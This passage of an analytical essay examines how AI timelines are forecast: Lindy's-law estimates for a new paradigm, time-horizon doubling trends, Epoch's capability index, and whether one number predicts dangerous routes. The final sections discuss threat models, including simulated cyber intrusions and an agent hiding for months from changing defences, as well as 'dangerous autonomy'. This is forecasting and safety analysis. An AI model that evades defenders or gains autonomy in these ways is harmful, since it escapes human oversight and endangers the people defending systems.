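If today's approach can't supply the missing abilities, even with AI doing much of the research, developers will need a new paradigm. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing one doesn't mean the danger is far off. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long as it already has.

The rule behind his figures can be derived in two lines. Suppose the last comparable advance came $T$ years ago and the next will come in $t$ years. If the present is a random moment in the gap between them, the fraction of the gap that has already passed, $T/(T+t)$, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The chance that the next advance comes within $t$ years is therefore

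$$P = 1-\frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{t+T}.$$

Alexander dates the transformer and the language model to 2017, nine years before he wrote, so $T = 9$. The chance of an equally important advance within three years is $3/(3+9) = 25\%$. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago ($T$) | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
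|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| Transformer and language model, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

All four dates come from Alexander's own list of landmarks, though he works out only the middle two. The answer depends almost entirely on which landmark one picks, and the rule gives no basis for choosing. It uses only the time since the last advance, so it would give the same answer for any field whose last big discovery was nine years old, however hard the remaining problem is. It also gives the chance of any equally important advance, which might have nothing to do with learning on the job.

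Alexander regards his numbers as an upper bound on the wait, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a new idea to spread faster than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computers to run large models. These arguments are better than the rule itself. But Alexander also says companies won't risk much on new approaches while the old one keeps improving, which could lengthen the wait.

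So the estimate is weak evidence for any particular date, but it is still a fair reply to someone who thinks that "we need a new paradigm" means "not for decades". To defend that view, they have to explain why this discovery should take much longer than earlier ones.

### From one trend to a date

Other forecasters start from measured trends. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. For the trend in time horizons, the basic calculation is short. If the horizon is now $h$ and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a required length $H$ after

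$$d \times \log_2\frac{H}{h} \text{ months}.$$

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. METR's longer series, which goes back to 2019, gives about seven months. The results below start from 16 hours in May 2026.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 24 months |
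| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 months | 72 months |

Nobody knows which row applies, but on the faster trend, making the requirement ten times as long delays the forecast date by only about 13 months. Forecasters who disagree widely about the requirement can therefore still roughly agree on the date.

The group's forecasting model, published at the end of 2025, adds several steps. It lets each doubling be easier or harder than the one before, and uses the result to estimate when an "automated coder" could replace all of a leading company's programmers. Estimates of how much AI already speeds up coding help set the strength of the feedback in the model. A second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. The model still relies mainly on one measure of progress, because coding ability and research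 taste both improve with effective compute.

Revenue is a cruder check. If a company earning \$100 billion a year tripled its revenue annually, it would pass \$10 trillion in a little over four years. By then, its AI would presumably be doing a large part of the world's work. But revenue measures what customers will pay for. A system with few customers could automate AI research inside its developer, and one that sells well might be unable to do research.

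None of these three measures accounts separately for learning on the job. A forecaster who thinks it matters can raise the required horizon, which is reasonable if long tasks demand more of every ability, including learning. This doesn't work if the ability is absent, because METR's self-contained tasks would never reveal that. Coding speed-up comes from people using AI in their actual work, so it will reflect any gap that slows them down. But the gap will show up too late if the forecaster has assumed that the speed-up will continue on its present curve.

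### What a capability index captures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. It works much like the scoring of school exams in which pupils sit different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

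A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. According to Zvi, Epoch switched to a Bayesian version in November 2026. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 is at 150, and GPT-6 Astra was at 167 in September. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an invented slope of 0.1, GPT-5 should score 50% and Astra about 85%.

Models improve so fast that no single benchmark stays useful for long, so the index combines many benchmarks on one scale. It can include both a benchmark that the weakest models fail and one that the strongest have mastered, provided some models in between have taken both. A test on which every model scores zero would barely change the estimates of the models' capabilities, because those scores fit any sufficiently high difficulty. If someone added a test of learning over six months and every model scored zero, the index would still rise as models improved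 on other benchmarks, even if their scores on this test stayed at zero.

How much a single number loses depends on how closely the scores move together. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that one underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in open models' scores on standard benchmarks. For comparison, if ten benchmarks all correlated with each other at $\rho = 0.8$, the largest factor would account for

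$$\frac{1+(10-1)\times0.8}{10} = 82\%$$

of the variation. That is a strong common factor, but it partly reflects the choice of models. A collection that ranges from very small models to large ones will show high correlations, just as height and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15. Among models of similar strength, the differences between abilities count for more.

Greg Burnham of Epoch found such a difference in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After general capability, the next largest factor separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the reverse profile. Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first type. The split is even bigger on ARC Prize's tests, where some smaller models do well on the static puzzles but score close to zero on the games.

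The cause of the correlation matters as much as its size. Abilities might rise together because they depend on one underlying skill, in which case an ability that nobody trains should rise too. They might also rise together because companies work on all the popular benchmarks at the same time, and then an ability that has no benchmark or is hard to practise could improve more slowly. The available scores fit both explanations. Tests of abilities that developers neglect would provide the best evidence, but those abilities have the fewest tests.

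### When one number is enough

Take a route to harm that requires several abilities, and suppose each of them is some function $f_i$ of overall capability $C$ that always rises with it. The route then opens at

$$C^{*} = \max_i f_i^{-1}(t_i),$$

which is the capability at which the last required ability reaches its level $t_i$. In that case a scalar model is exactly right, however uneven the abilities are, because the unevenness is already built into the functions. A forecaster doesn't need equal scores on coding and planning. It is enough that both depend on the same quantity and that someone knows where the slowest one crosses its threshold.

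This roughly describes short computer intrusions. Newer models are better at coding, planning and discovering hidden rules, and Mythos completed more steps of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack than Opus 4.6 did. For such operations, a ten-point rise on a capability index is a reason to expect more danger, though the index doesn't show what score would be too dangerous.

The formula fails if a required ability doesn't depend on $C$. If learning from months of experience stays near zero however large the model, the maximum is infinite and scaling alone never opens the route. Someone who watched only the index would then wrongly warn that an agent could hide for months from people who keep changing their defences. On the research route, no one has shown whether judgement about experiments follows the general trend or lags behind it. The rejected results in the study by Kirgis and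 colleagues suggest a lag, but two projects can't show whether the lag is shrinking in newer models.

A single measure of progress can also be falsely reassuring. If a system lacks only one ability needed for a route to dangerous autonomy, adding it opens that route at once, even though the index may hardly change. In June 2025, Patel similarly predicted that models would suddenly become much more valuable once they could learn on the job. A better harness can supply the missing ability without a new model. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol's memory in ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.
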